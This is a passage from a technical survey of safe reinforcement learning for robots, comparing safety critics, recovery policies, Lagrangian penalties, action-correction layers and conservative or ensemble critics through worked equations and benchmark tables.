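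Recovery RL was also tested on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, imprecise arms. Using only camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the better of an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian method. That score excludes the 649 constraint violations in the 6,000 recorded steps used for pre-training.

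The remaining failures had different causes. The recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of violations on the block-lifting task and more than 80% in a simulated maze. On the surgical robot, it was not in control for any, so every violation followed an action that the critic had scored as safe enough. A better recovery policy could have helped on the first two tasks but not on the surgical robot.

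The settings probably explain some of the failed recoveries. In the maze, the discount was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so even an exact critic would flag a failure that was certain to happen only two steps ahead. On the block-lifting task, an exact critic would flag it four or six steps ahead, depending on the recovery policy. If the failure became unavoidable earlier than that, the recovery policy took over too late.

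Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the critic to alert a human supervisor instead when a recovery policy is hard to learn. A person would need much more warning than a few control steps.

### Penalising risk during training

A Lagrangian method uses the critic only to train the policy. Zhang and colleagues implement it with a cost critic $Q_c$, which predicts the discounted number of future unsafe steps. With $Q_r$ as the ordinary reward critic, the policy $\pi$ learns to minimise

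$$-Q_r(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\,\big(Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - \epsilon\big),$$

averaged over the states in a training batch. The multiplier follows the usual Lagrangian rule, with the predicted cost in place of the measured one:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,\big(\overline{Q_c} - \epsilon\big)\Big).$$

Here $\overline{Q_c}$ is the average predicted cost over the batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. As in SQRL, the penalty can grow before any failure happens, but it still grows slowly.

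Suppose that near a wall, coasting has a predicted cost of 0.3 and braking 0.05, the limit is 0.1, and coasting earns 0.9 more reward. The policy chooses braking only when the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds $0.9/0.25 = 3.6$. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, its step size $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the robot always coasts, each update adds $0.01 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 0.002$, so the switch takes 1,800 updates. With one update per 0.1-second step, the robot would keep coasting for three minutes, even though the critic's predictions were accurate from the start.

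After the switch, the average predicted cost is below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls until coasting scores better again. A larger step size shortens the delay but makes these swings larger. Zhang and colleagues saw such oscillations in their learning curves and recommend updating the multiplier much more slowly than the policy.

A good starting value for the multiplier avoids part of the delay, but it is hard to guess. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that the initial multiplier strongly affected their Lagrangian baseline, and the best values ranged from 10 to 5,000 across their tasks. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stronger version of the Lagrangian method that sets the multiplier by PID control, a standard engineering method that responds to the current excess and its rate of change as well as the accumulated excess.

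A single multiplier also responds only to the average predicted cost across states. If 99% of states have a predicted cost of 0.05 and 1% have a cost of 1, the average is about 0.06, which is below the limit of 0.1. The multiplier therefore falls even though some states are very dangerous. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) instead trains a network to output a separate multiplier for each state. Zhang and colleagues included FAC in their comparison and found it especially sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate.

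Even with a well-tuned penalty, nothing checks the trained policy's actions before the machine executes them. *GUARD* notes that its Lagrangian method has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated wheeled robot trained with a Lagrangian method tracked competitively in some episodes, but the worst of ten trained models completed no episode safely.

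### Stepping down the critic's slope

The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, combines a training penalty with a correction at run time. It first trains the policy to minimise

$$-Q_r(s,\pi(s)) + \kappa\,\max\big(0,\ Q_c(s,\pi(s)) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed weight, 5 in their experiments. Unlike a Lagrangian multiplier, this weight has its full strength from the first update. In the example of the robot near the wall, the penalty for coasting is $5 \times 0.2 = 1$, which already outweighs the extra reward of 0.9. The penalty also applies to each state separately, so safe states cannot cancel out dangerous ones.

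Zhang and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to solving the Lagrangian problem with a separate multiplier for each state, if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. In practice that value is unknown and the policy network only approximates the solution, so its actions can still be unsafe.

The second stage therefore corrects each proposal with small steps down the critic's slope:

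$$a_{k+1} = a_k - \frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\,\max\big(0,\ Q_c(s,a_k) - \epsilon\big)$$

$Z_k$ is the largest absolute value among the slope's components, so dividing by it makes the fastest-changing component of the action move by exactly $\eta = 0.05$. Once the predicted cost falls to the threshold, the slope of the maximum is zero and the action stops changing. Otherwise the layer stops after 20 steps.

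For example, suppose a policy proposes the action $(1,1)$ with a predicted cost of 0.25, the threshold is 0.1, and the slope of the predicted cost is $(0.4, 0.2)$ everywhere. Each step changes the action by $(-0.05, -0.025)$ and lowers the predicted cost by 0.025. After six steps, the action is $(0.7, 0.85)$ and the predicted cost is 0.1.

A linear safety layer would find the same action in one calculation, because the slope in this example is constant. With small steps, the critic evaluates the action again after each one, so the correction can follow a curved boundary. But the steps can lead to a local minimum or to an action whose risk the critic underestimates.

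Twenty steps of 0.05 can change each component of the action by at most 1. If actions range from −1 to 1 and a robot proposes full acceleration, the layer can reduce this to coasting but can't make the robot brake. When only full braking is safe, the robot carries out an action that the critic still rates as dangerous. Dividing by $Z_k$ also keeps the steps at full size where the slope is nearly zero, so small errors in the network can determine their direction.

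The layer therefore needs a policy whose proposals are already nearly safe. Zhang and colleagues tested each stage separately on a four-legged robot with a speed limit and a quadrotor that has to follow a path. The table shows average returns and the percentage of unsafe steps.

| Version | Four-legged robot: return | Unsafe steps | Quadrotor: return | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and correction | 966 | 0.6% | 242 | 0.1% |
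| Penalty only | 1,016 | 5.1% | 242 | 0.5% |
| Correction only | 989 | 38.9% | 212 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 1,382 | 95.3% | 245 | 24.2% |

The correction alone was far from enough on the four-legged robot, whose unconstrained policy exceeded the limit at almost every step. On the quadrotor, it worked about as well as the penalty but gave a lower return. With both stages, five correction steps were enough for most decisions on the four-legged robot.

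### Solving for the correction

The differentiable shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* replaces these repeated steps with a safety layer's closed-form solution. Its critic predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps. A high score means safety, the reverse of SQRL's convention.

The critic learns from labels instead of a Bellman equation. After each run, every state gets a label of 1 if the robot did not fall within the next $H$ steps and 0 if it did. Falls that come sooner have more weight in training. As the policy improves, falls become rare, so the method keeps the states that preceded them in a separate buffer and draws 80% of each training batch from it. This keeps the critic accurate on states that lead to falls, but it probably makes the scores too low to read as true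 probabilities of not falling.

Five separately initialised critics score each situation. The method combines their scores with conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average of the most pessimistic 40% of the scores. If the scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the plain average is 0.79, but the CVaR is 0.6, the average of the lowest two.

The shield then limits how quickly the score may fall. With the published settings, it may lose at most half of its distance above a margin of 0.5 in one step. From a score of 0.9, it may therefore fall to 0.7. If the proposed action would lower it to 0.6, the shortfall is 0.1, and the correction is

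$$\frac{0.1}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\rho}\; g,$$

where $g$ is the slope of the score with respect to the action, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, and $\rho$ is the price of slack, set to 1,000. With $g = (0.2, 0.1)$, the correction is $(0.4, 0.2)$.

The five scores in this example have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the slack adds only 0.00003 to a denominator of 0.05 and hardly changes the result. The slack has a noticeable effect only where the slope is close to zero, and even there the correction can reach about 9. Like the safety layer's closed form, the formula ignores action limits. The shield also doesn't score the corrected action again, so it can miss curvature in the critic that USL might account for.

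During training, a small extra loss encourages the policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones. The paper compares the new shield with PPO alone and with PPO plus a learned barrier function. All policies were trained with random variations in the simulator, then tested on flat and uneven ground with either action noise or sudden pushes. PPO alone failed quickly as noise became more frequent. The new shield had the highest success rates overall, and its advantage over PPO was clearest at moderate to high noise.

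The critic worked best overall when it predicted 25 steps (half a second) ahead, compared with horizons of 1, 10 and 50 steps. With a horizon of 1, the shield reacted too late to strong disturbances. With a horizon of 50, the critic was harder to train and the shield intervened too often, which lowered returns and sometimes success rates. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value the main results used.

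The two versions of this shield mentioned earlier differ in their critics. One has a state-only critic and relies on the simulator's standard model to predict the next state. The other has a state-action critic, which learns the effect of each action from data.

The state-action critic did better with pushes and uneven ground, and slightly better with occasional action noise, but worse when large noise was frequent. The paper attributes this to the noisy actions going directly into the critic, which makes it more sensitive to them. Learning the effect of actions therefore avoids relying on one model, but it makes the critic depend on the range of actions in the training data.

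Another test compared the state-action critic with SafeFall, an earlier predictor of falls in humanoid robots. On flat ground, the critic gave its first warning 30 steps before a fall, compared with 12 for SafeFall. But it missed 8% of unsafe cases on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, and these misses are its most dangerous kind of error. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 60%, which is hard to reconcile with error rates below 20%, so the exact figures may be unreliable. All these tests were in simulation.

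### Results on common tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared USL with four earlier methods in SafeRL-Kit, a software package that trains all of them on top of the same algorithm, TD3. They used the same six tasks and the same binary cost for unsafe steps as in their test of the linear safety layer. Each cell in the table shows the final return followed by the percentage of unsafe steps, averaged over five runs.

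| Task | TD3 alone | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian | USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 1,382; 95.3% | 936; 12.7% | 966; 15.1% | 897; 27.2% | 966; 0.6% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 238; 12.9% | 223; 7.0% | 204; 0.1% | 232; 0.03% | 228; 0% |
| Quadrotor following a path | 249; 48.4% | 206; 18.8% | 229; 6.2% | 241; 5.8% | 242; 0.2% |
| Navigation around hazards | 13.7; 5.4% | 13.6; 5.2% | 12.2; 4.1% | 12.3; 2.5% | 6.4; 1.5% |
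| Robot arm pushing a cube | 0.16; 12.6% | 0.55; 6.3% | 0.89; 0.7% | 0.77; 6.3% | 0.96; 0.2% |
| Driving | 0.80; 3.8% | 0.73; 2.6% | 0.78; 2.8% | 0.74; 1.9% | 0.73; 0.9% |

Of the methods compared, USL had the fewest unsafe steps on every task except driving, where FAC had slightly fewer. USL gave up little reward compared with the other safe methods except on navigation, where it earned about half as much as Recovery RL or the Lagrangian method. Zhang and colleagues describe USL's returns as higher or competitive across tasks, but the navigation result doesn't fit that description.

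Much of USL's advantage over the Lagrangian method seems to come from the fixed penalty. With the penalty but no correction at run time, 5.1% of USL's steps were unsafe on the four-legged robot and 0.5% on the quadrotor, compared with 27.2% and 5.8% for the Lagrangian method. A team that cannot correct actions at run time could therefore still benefit from training with the penalty.

Recovery RL does worse in this comparison than in its inventors' own tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weak results to errors in the estimated risk. They mention no offline pre-training, which Thananjeyan and colleagues found critical. None of the methods was safe during training. On the quadrotor, 25% of training steps were unsafe with Recovery RL, 12% with the Lagrangian method and 5% with USL.

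Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The safety layer and the Lagrangian method have identical violation rates and error margins on the cube task, so one is probably a copying error. TD3's violation rate on the quadrotor is 48.4% in the main comparison but 24.2% in the test of USL's two stages.

USL needs the most computation. On an ordinary desktop computer, it took 2.5 milliseconds per decision, about three times as long as the safety layer, four times as long as Recovery RL and five times as long as the Lagrangian method. That still allows 400 decisions per second, which is enough for many robots.

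A newer comparison by another group supports part of this ranking. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, tested the methods on a simulated car crossing a junction without traffic lights. One test used random destinations and normal traffic, and the other used left turns through denser traffic than in training. Each episode ended in success, a violation such as a collision, or a timeout with the car stuck. The table shows averages over three training runs.

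| Method | Normal traffic: success | Stuck | Violation | Dense traffic: success | Stuck | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic alone | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% |
| Safety layer | 77.3% | 0.2% | 22.5% | 63.3% | 0.6% | 36.1% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| Lagrangian | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 67.8% | 9.4% | 23.1% |
| USL | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 81.6% | 1.9% | 16.5% |

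USL again did best overall among the methods that both groups tested, and its results varied less between runs than those of most others. Agents with the safety layer committed slightly more violations than agents with no safety method, which Li and colleagues attribute to the layer's linear approximation. But there were only three runs, and their results differed widely, so the layer may have had no effect.

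Recovery RL had about as few violations as USL in dense traffic, but the car got stuck in almost half of the episodes, which a count of violations alone would not show. Zhang and colleagues had described how this can happen. The task policy drives toward the junction, the recovery policy stops the car or turns it away, and the task policy then drives toward the junction again. The car never crosses, even though both policies are doing what they learned to do.

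Li and colleagues' own method corrects actions with a high-order barrier function. It tightens the constraint when the policy is unusually uncertain and relaxes it at ordinary levels of uncertainty to let the car drive less cautiously. The better of its two versions had violation rates of 4.5% in normal traffic and 7.9% in dense traffic. These low rates support the design in these tests, but because the constraint is sometimes relaxed, the car does not always satisfy the original barrier condition.

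Small corrections and recovery policies have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) does this with a guardrail that leaves the original policy unchanged. The guardrail accepts an action when the predicted risk is low, adjusts it using the critic's gradient when the risk is moderate, and hands control to a recovery policy when the risk is high. It reduced collisions on navigation, reaching and object-moving tasks, and the two responses worked best together. However, if the critic rates a dangerous action as low-risk, the guardrail accepts it.

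## How errors in the safety critic cause failures, and how critics are made cautious

A shield, guardrail or recovery rule lets an action through when the safety critic gives it a low risk score. If the score is wrong, no other check stops the action. Even when the critic's average error is small, many dangerous actions can get through, because the filter and the policy both search for actions with low scores and so find the critic's underestimates much more often than random selection would.

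### Selecting the most flattering error

Suppose a policy proposes 100 candidate actions in some state, each with a true failure probability of 0.10. The safety threshold is 0.05, so a perfect critic would reject them all. The learned critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. An action passes if its error is −0.05 or lower, which has a probability of 0.16. On average, about 16 of the 100 actions pass, and the chance that none does is about 3 in 100 million.

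Taking the action with the lowest score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one of the 100 actions has a true risk of 0.02, while the other 99 still have a risk of 0.10. The safest action has the lowest score only about 20% of the time, because the critic can greatly underestimate the risk of any of the other 99.

Neural networks usually give similar actions similar scores, so the errors in those scores are correlated. If all 100 errors were identical, either every action would pass or none would, and the chance of accepting a dangerous one would fall to 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, the chance would be about 84%. Correlation therefore makes a mistake less likely in any one state, but where the shared error is low enough, every candidate passes, and the agent repeats the mistake each time it visits that state until a failure corrects the critic.

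This explanation of how errors cause failures rests on arithmetic rather than measurement. In a real critic, the strength of the effect depends on the size and correlation of the errors, which an engineer would have to measure.

### Underestimates that build up in training

The same selection happens during training when the Bellman target uses the lowest value among the next actions. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, point out that noise with an average of zero no longer averages zero after a minimum:

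$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a'}\big(Q_c(s',a') + \text{noise}\big)\right] \le \min_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

For example, suppose three next actions each have a true value of 0.10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the three noisy values averages 0.058. With a discount of 0.7, the value one step earlier is then about 0.03 too low. If every earlier step adds independent noise of the same size, the underestimate approaches 0.10, which is as large as the true risk.

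SQRL's critic averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking the minimum. However, a policy that learns to prefer actions with low predicted risk will increasingly choose those whose risk the critic underestimates, which brings back part of the bias that taking the minimum would cause.

Gao and colleagues measured cost underestimation in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and in the Lagrangian method with PID control. During training, they compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several simulated tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much of this bias comes from minimising over noise, or how many violations the bias caused.

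### Failure labels that run out

A filter that works well also leaves its critic fewer failures to learn from. If 1% of an unfiltered agent's steps end in failure, a training batch of 256 steps contains 2.6 failures on average. A filter that prevents 95% of them lowers the average to 0.13, and 88% of batches then contain no failures.

The critic's scores for blocked actions can then drift. Each update on safe steps also shifts the network's output for similar actions, and few failures remain to push it back up. Eventually the filter may let a dangerous action through, the robot fails, and the critic learns the danger again. Gao and colleagues cite 2016 work by Lipton and colleagues on a similar cycle, in which agents forget bad states and periodically return to them. The filter plausibly contributes to such a cycle, but Gao and colleagues did not measure its effect.

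*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) aims for a low failure rate instead of zero, because an agent that learns online from a binary failure signal has to fail a few times. One remedy for forgetting is to store failures separately and replay them often, as the receding-horizon critic does with falls.

### States and actions outside the training data

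A critic must also score actions unlike any in its data, and nothing in training ensures that these scores are high. This matters most when the agent learns from a fixed dataset, because it cannot try an action to find out whether the score was right. For this reason, Keswani and colleagues take the minimum over recorded actions only. They do this by training a separate state value $V_h$ with a lopsided squared error:

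$$\big|\omega - \mathbf{1}[u > 0]\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)$$

The bracket is 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ lies between 0.5 and 1. With $\omega = 0.9$, an estimate that is too high for an action counts nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If a dataset contains two equally common actions in a state, with worst violations of −1 (safe) and +1 (unsafe), the best fit is $V_h = -0.8$. This is close to the safer action's value, and training the critic this way never requires evaluating an action outside the data. For extra caution, Keswani and colleagues train two critics and use the higher of their danger scores.

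Some indirect evidence for this route comes from online use. Fontanari and colleagues attributed the excess failures of their filtered Hopper policy to unfamiliar states, but their test did not isolate that cause.

### A loss that raises danger scores

Bharadhwaj and colleagues address these errors by training the critic to overestimate danger. Their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), adapts conservative Q-learning, an algorithm for learning from fixed datasets. The original algorithm lowers the predicted reward of actions that the policy prefers but that the data do not support. CSC reverses the sign, so the critic raises their predicted danger:

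$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q_C(s,a)\right]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\big(Q_C(s,a) - y\big)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is the replay buffer, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the usual Bellman target. When minimised, the first term raises the scores of actions drawn from the policy, the second lowers the scores of recorded actions, and the third keeps the critic close to the target. The experiments used a weight of $\alpha = 0.5$.

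To see how large the adjustment is, suppose the critic could set each value separately, without generalising between actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $p_D(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in that state. If coasting and braking each make up half of the records but the current policy coasts 60% of the time, coasting gets an extra $0.5\times(1.2-1) = 0.1$. Braking gets $0.5\times(0.8-1) = -0.1$.

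The average adjustment over the policy's choices is $0.6\times0.1 - 0.4\times0.1 = 0.02$, so the critic overestimates danger on average. But it underestimates the danger of any action that the policy takes less often than it appears in the data. If the policy braked 60% of the time instead, the critic would subtract 0.1 from the danger of coasting. A filter that searches for the lowest score would tend to find these reduced scores.

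The loss works better for actions that the filter has blocked. The policy still proposes these actions, but they no longer enter the buffer, so the ratio becomes very large and the score rises to its cap of 1. This counteracts the drift that missing failure labels would otherwise allow.

### The filter and its threshold

CSC also filters actions during training. The agent draws an action from the policy, carries it out if $Q_C(s,a) \le \epsilon$, and otherwise draws again. The threshold changes from one round of training to the next:

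$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C)$$

The limit $\chi$ is the failure probability the engineer allows per episode, and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, rewards and costs matter over roughly 100 steps, so each action may use a hundredth of the remaining allowance.

This makes the threshold tiny. With $\chi = 0.03$, it is at most 0.0003, and it reaches that only after a round with no failures. It is zero in the first round because the algorithm initializes $\hat V_C$ to $\chi$. After a round in which 5% of episodes failed, it is −0.0002, which no probability can meet because probabilities can't be negative.

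Few neural networks can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.0003 from a risk of 0.003. In the example with 100 candidate actions, each with a true risk of 0.10, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0003 cuts each action's chance of passing from 16% to 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of them passes is still 90%.

The agent also cannot keep drawing actions indefinitely, so in practice it draws 100 and takes the one with the lowest score among those that pass the threshold. If none passes, it takes the lowest-scoring action anyway. Taken literally, both rules select the lowest-scoring of the 100 actions, so the threshold has no effect on what the robot does. The filter's reliability then depends on how well the critic ranks those actions.

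The policy update provides a second form of control. It maximises reward while a Lagrangian penalty keeps predicted danger within the limit. It also limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new policy differs from the old one, to $\delta = 0.01$, so the agent shouldn't suddenly start to behave in ways the critic has never seen.

### Fewer failures, but not zero

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds and episodes of up to 500 steps.

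| Task | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Point robot crosses a maze with traps | its health counter, which falls by 1 for each step in a trap, drops from 25 to 0 |
| Car crosses a maze with traps | its health counter runs out |
| Robot arm pushes an upright block | the block topples |
| Robot arm pushes a block inside a marked area | the block's centre leaves the area |
| Four-legged robot walks as fast as possible | the robot falls |

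"Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration" compares its method, CSC, with CPO, an unconstrained agent, the same unconstrained agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and an agent with 20 safety critics. Every agent on the walking task started from a controller that could already stand.

CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better task reward. CPO and the 20 critics also eventually reached a failure rate near zero, but CSC reached it much earlier. This is an advantage because early failures damage a machine as much as later ones.

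It is less clear from the results how much of this advantage comes from the conservative loss. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance. If the size of the overestimate were decisive, a hundredfold change in $\alpha$ should have changed performance. It may have had little effect because the policy changed so slowly that it stayed close to the recorded data, which keeps the adjustment small for any $\alpha$.

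The agent still failed with $\chi = 0$, when it should accept no risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures to the critic's large errors early in training. They report that failure rates generally fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Making an untrained critic cautious does not help, because it ranks candidate actions almost at random, and the lowest-scoring action may be as dangerous as any other.

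In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues added 1,000 recorded steps to the buffer before training, each labeled with whether the car was in a trap. This significantly lowered the failure rate, and CSC benefited more than the other methods. For a real machine, such labels might come from old accident logs or from people who mark dangerous states by hand.

### A bound that exceeds one

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy. With high probability,

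$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi + P + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}, \qquad P = \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\zeta$ accounts for the error in estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes. $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of how much the new policy's actions add to the risk. The policy-change term $P$ accounts for the new policy taking the agent to different states. It includes $\epsilon_C$, the largest average change in risk that the new policy's actions cause in any state.

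The experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose the new policy changes the risk by at most one percentage point in any state, so $\epsilon_C = 0.01$. The policy-change term is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.01}{0.01^2} \approx 14.$$

A failure probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound rules out no possible value unless overestimation offsets the 14. The bound divides the overestimate $\Delta$ by 0.01, so an overestimate of 0.14 would be enough.

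But such a large overestimate conflicts with other parts of the method. The proof requires the predicted average increase in risk to be no more than the threshold, which is at most 0.0003. If the prediction is 0.14 too high, the new actions have to lower the true risk by about 14 percentage points on average, which is impossible for a policy that fails only 3% of the time.

The published condition is even harder to meet. Because $\epsilon_C$ is unknown before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its worst possible value, 2. The overestimate then has to exceed 28, but they cap the critic's output at 1. The other way to get a useful bound would be to change the policy more slowly. With $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, reducing the policy-change term to 0.03 requires a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which is roughly 200,000 times smaller than the value they used.

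A second theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the limit $\chi$ shrinks over time at the right rate, the total grows at most with the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as much training causes at most about twice as many failures. The proof drops the policy-change term together with the overestimate. This is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to outweigh the policy-change term, so this theorem has the same problem as the first.

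Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot account precisely for the neural network's errors, and that the cap of 100 draws breaks the safety condition early in training. The evidence for CSC is therefore the drop in failures in simulation rather than the theoretical bound.

### Raising the cost only near known danger

Gao and colleagues try to correct underestimation without making the critic pessimistic everywhere. Their method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them.

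The method first compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers with a random matrix, which roughly preserves distances between states. It then finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and computes

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2 + 0.001}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. If all ten are identical to the current state, the extra cost is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. At a distance of 0.1 it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. The method rescales these values before use.

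The critic's target becomes $c + \beta c^I + \gamma Q_C(s',a')$. The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic's prediction is below the discounted cost the agent actually incurred, and falls when it is above. It also shrinks over time, so the extra cost $\beta c^I$ should eventually disappear and leave an unbiased estimate. Gao and colleagues prove that this happens if the critic is a lookup table and the agent visits every state and action infinitely often, but neither condition holds for a neural network on a robot.

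They tested MICE with six seeds on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, for 10 million steps each. The underestimate shrank to almost nothing, and MICE violated constraints less than the other methods without losing reward. On the running tasks, they report zero constraint violations throughout training, meaning that the average cost stayed below the limit of 25 per episode, though the robots may still have exceeded the speed limit at times.

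When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. A constant raises the scores of both safe and dangerous actions, so it doesn't help the policy tell them apart.

The memory can flag only states similar to those where the agent has already incurred a cost, so it misses the first accident of each kind. It also stores the unsafe states of the previous policy, so that its warnings match current behaviour. A policy that has just become safe adds few new entries, and the memory may lose its record of old dangers as failure labels become rare.

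The MICE bound on constraint costs has the same policy-change term as the CSC bound, also divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. The memory-based cost lowers the bound, but this term can still make it too loose to be useful.

### Several critics instead of one

Another approach is to train several critics and use their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. The most cautious rule accepts an action only if every critic scores it below the threshold, which is the same as comparing the highest score with the threshold.

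In the example with 100 actions of true risk 0.10 and a threshold of 0.05, two independent critics both approve a given action 2.5% of the time, so at least one of the 100 actions passes 92% of the time. With five independent critics, a given action passes 0.01% of the time, and at least one of the 100 passes 1% of the time.

Real critics tend to make correlated errors, because they usually learn from the same data and targets. If the errors of the five critics have a correlation of 0.9, all five approve a given dangerous action 8% of the time, about 800 times as often as independent critics would. If errors still vary independently between actions, it is again almost certain that at least one of the 100 actions will pass.

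*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains such an ensemble of five cost critics, each with different starting weights and a random 80% of the samples in each update. The critics' predictions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.917, which shows that random starting weights and samples left them largely similar. This is not the correlation of their errors, because accurate critics would also agree.

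BCPPO adds a small penalty to the policy's training in proportion to the standard deviation of the critics' five predictions, rather than using the highest one. It discards the critics once training ends. The penalty applies only when the multiplier on the average cost is above zero, which was true for 14% of logged updates across all tasks and 0.1% of those on a four-legged robot.

Hou and colleagues then checked whether the critics disagreed more where their errors were larger. They ran 15 trained policies for 300 episodes and compared the predicted cost at each of 223,607 steps with the cost that followed. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, so disagreement did not indicate how wrong the critics were.

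The table shows how well disagreement picked out different kinds of cases. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means a case of the kind being picked out shows more disagreement than a case of the other kind three times out of four.

| What disagreement had to identify | Score |
|---|---|
| The 10% of predictions with the largest errors | 0.52 |
| Actions with random noise added | 0.57 |
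| A region removed from the training data, chosen along a random direction | 0.67 |
| A region removed from the training data, chosen by the size of the observation | 0.75 |
| Steps with a large, rare cost | 0.87 |

For the two removed regions, Hou and colleagues retrained the critics after deleting a fifth of the range of states and actions. Deleting the same amount of data at random gave scores of 0.57 and 0.59. The difference shows that disagreement between the critics responds to missing data. The high score for rare costs comes from only seven policies, because the other eight either never had such a cost or had one at every step.

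Disagreement among the five critics probably tracks error poorly because they all learn from the same Bellman target. If the target for an action is 0.02 but its true cost is 0.10, all five learn 0.02 and agree on the wrong value. When Hou and colleagues trained the critics on complete observed costs instead, disagreement tracked error better in one of their two tests.

### Critics that predict a range of outcomes

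An ordinary cost critic predicts the average cost, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose one action always has a cost of 1, while another has a cost of 0 in 95% of cases and 20 in the other 5%. Both have an average cost of 1. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of costs, so the policy can limit the CVaR, here the average of the worst 5% of costs. The CVaR is 1 for the first action and 20 for the second.

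The result depends on how the critic represents the distribution. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), a 2021 method that Hou and colleagues reproduced, assumes a normal distribution and learns its mean and variance. The second action has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so its CVaR under a normal distribution would be about 10, half the true value.

Another type of critic learns quantiles of the cost, which are the levels that the cost stays below with given probabilities. Hou and colleagues tested one with 32 outputs. If the probabilities are evenly spaced, the highest is about 98.4%, so a disaster with a probability of 1% doesn't affect any of the quantiles.

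Hou and colleagues compared these methods using an artificial cost made up of a small penalty for large actions and an occasional spike. The table shows results for two of their five tasks, averaged over five runs. Each cost is the average per step in the worst of 20 test episodes. The limits were 0.65 for navigation and 0.016 for the one-legged Hopper robot, but they apply to the average cost, not to the worst episode.

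| Method | Navigation: return | Navigation: worst cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4 | 0.173 | 773 | 0.013 |
| Quantile critic | 10.0 | 0.349 | 533 | 0.011 |
| WCSAC | 0.0 | 0.006 | 3,129 | 0.016 |
| Lagrangian method, average cost only | 18.8 | 2.013 | 3,498 | 0.099 |

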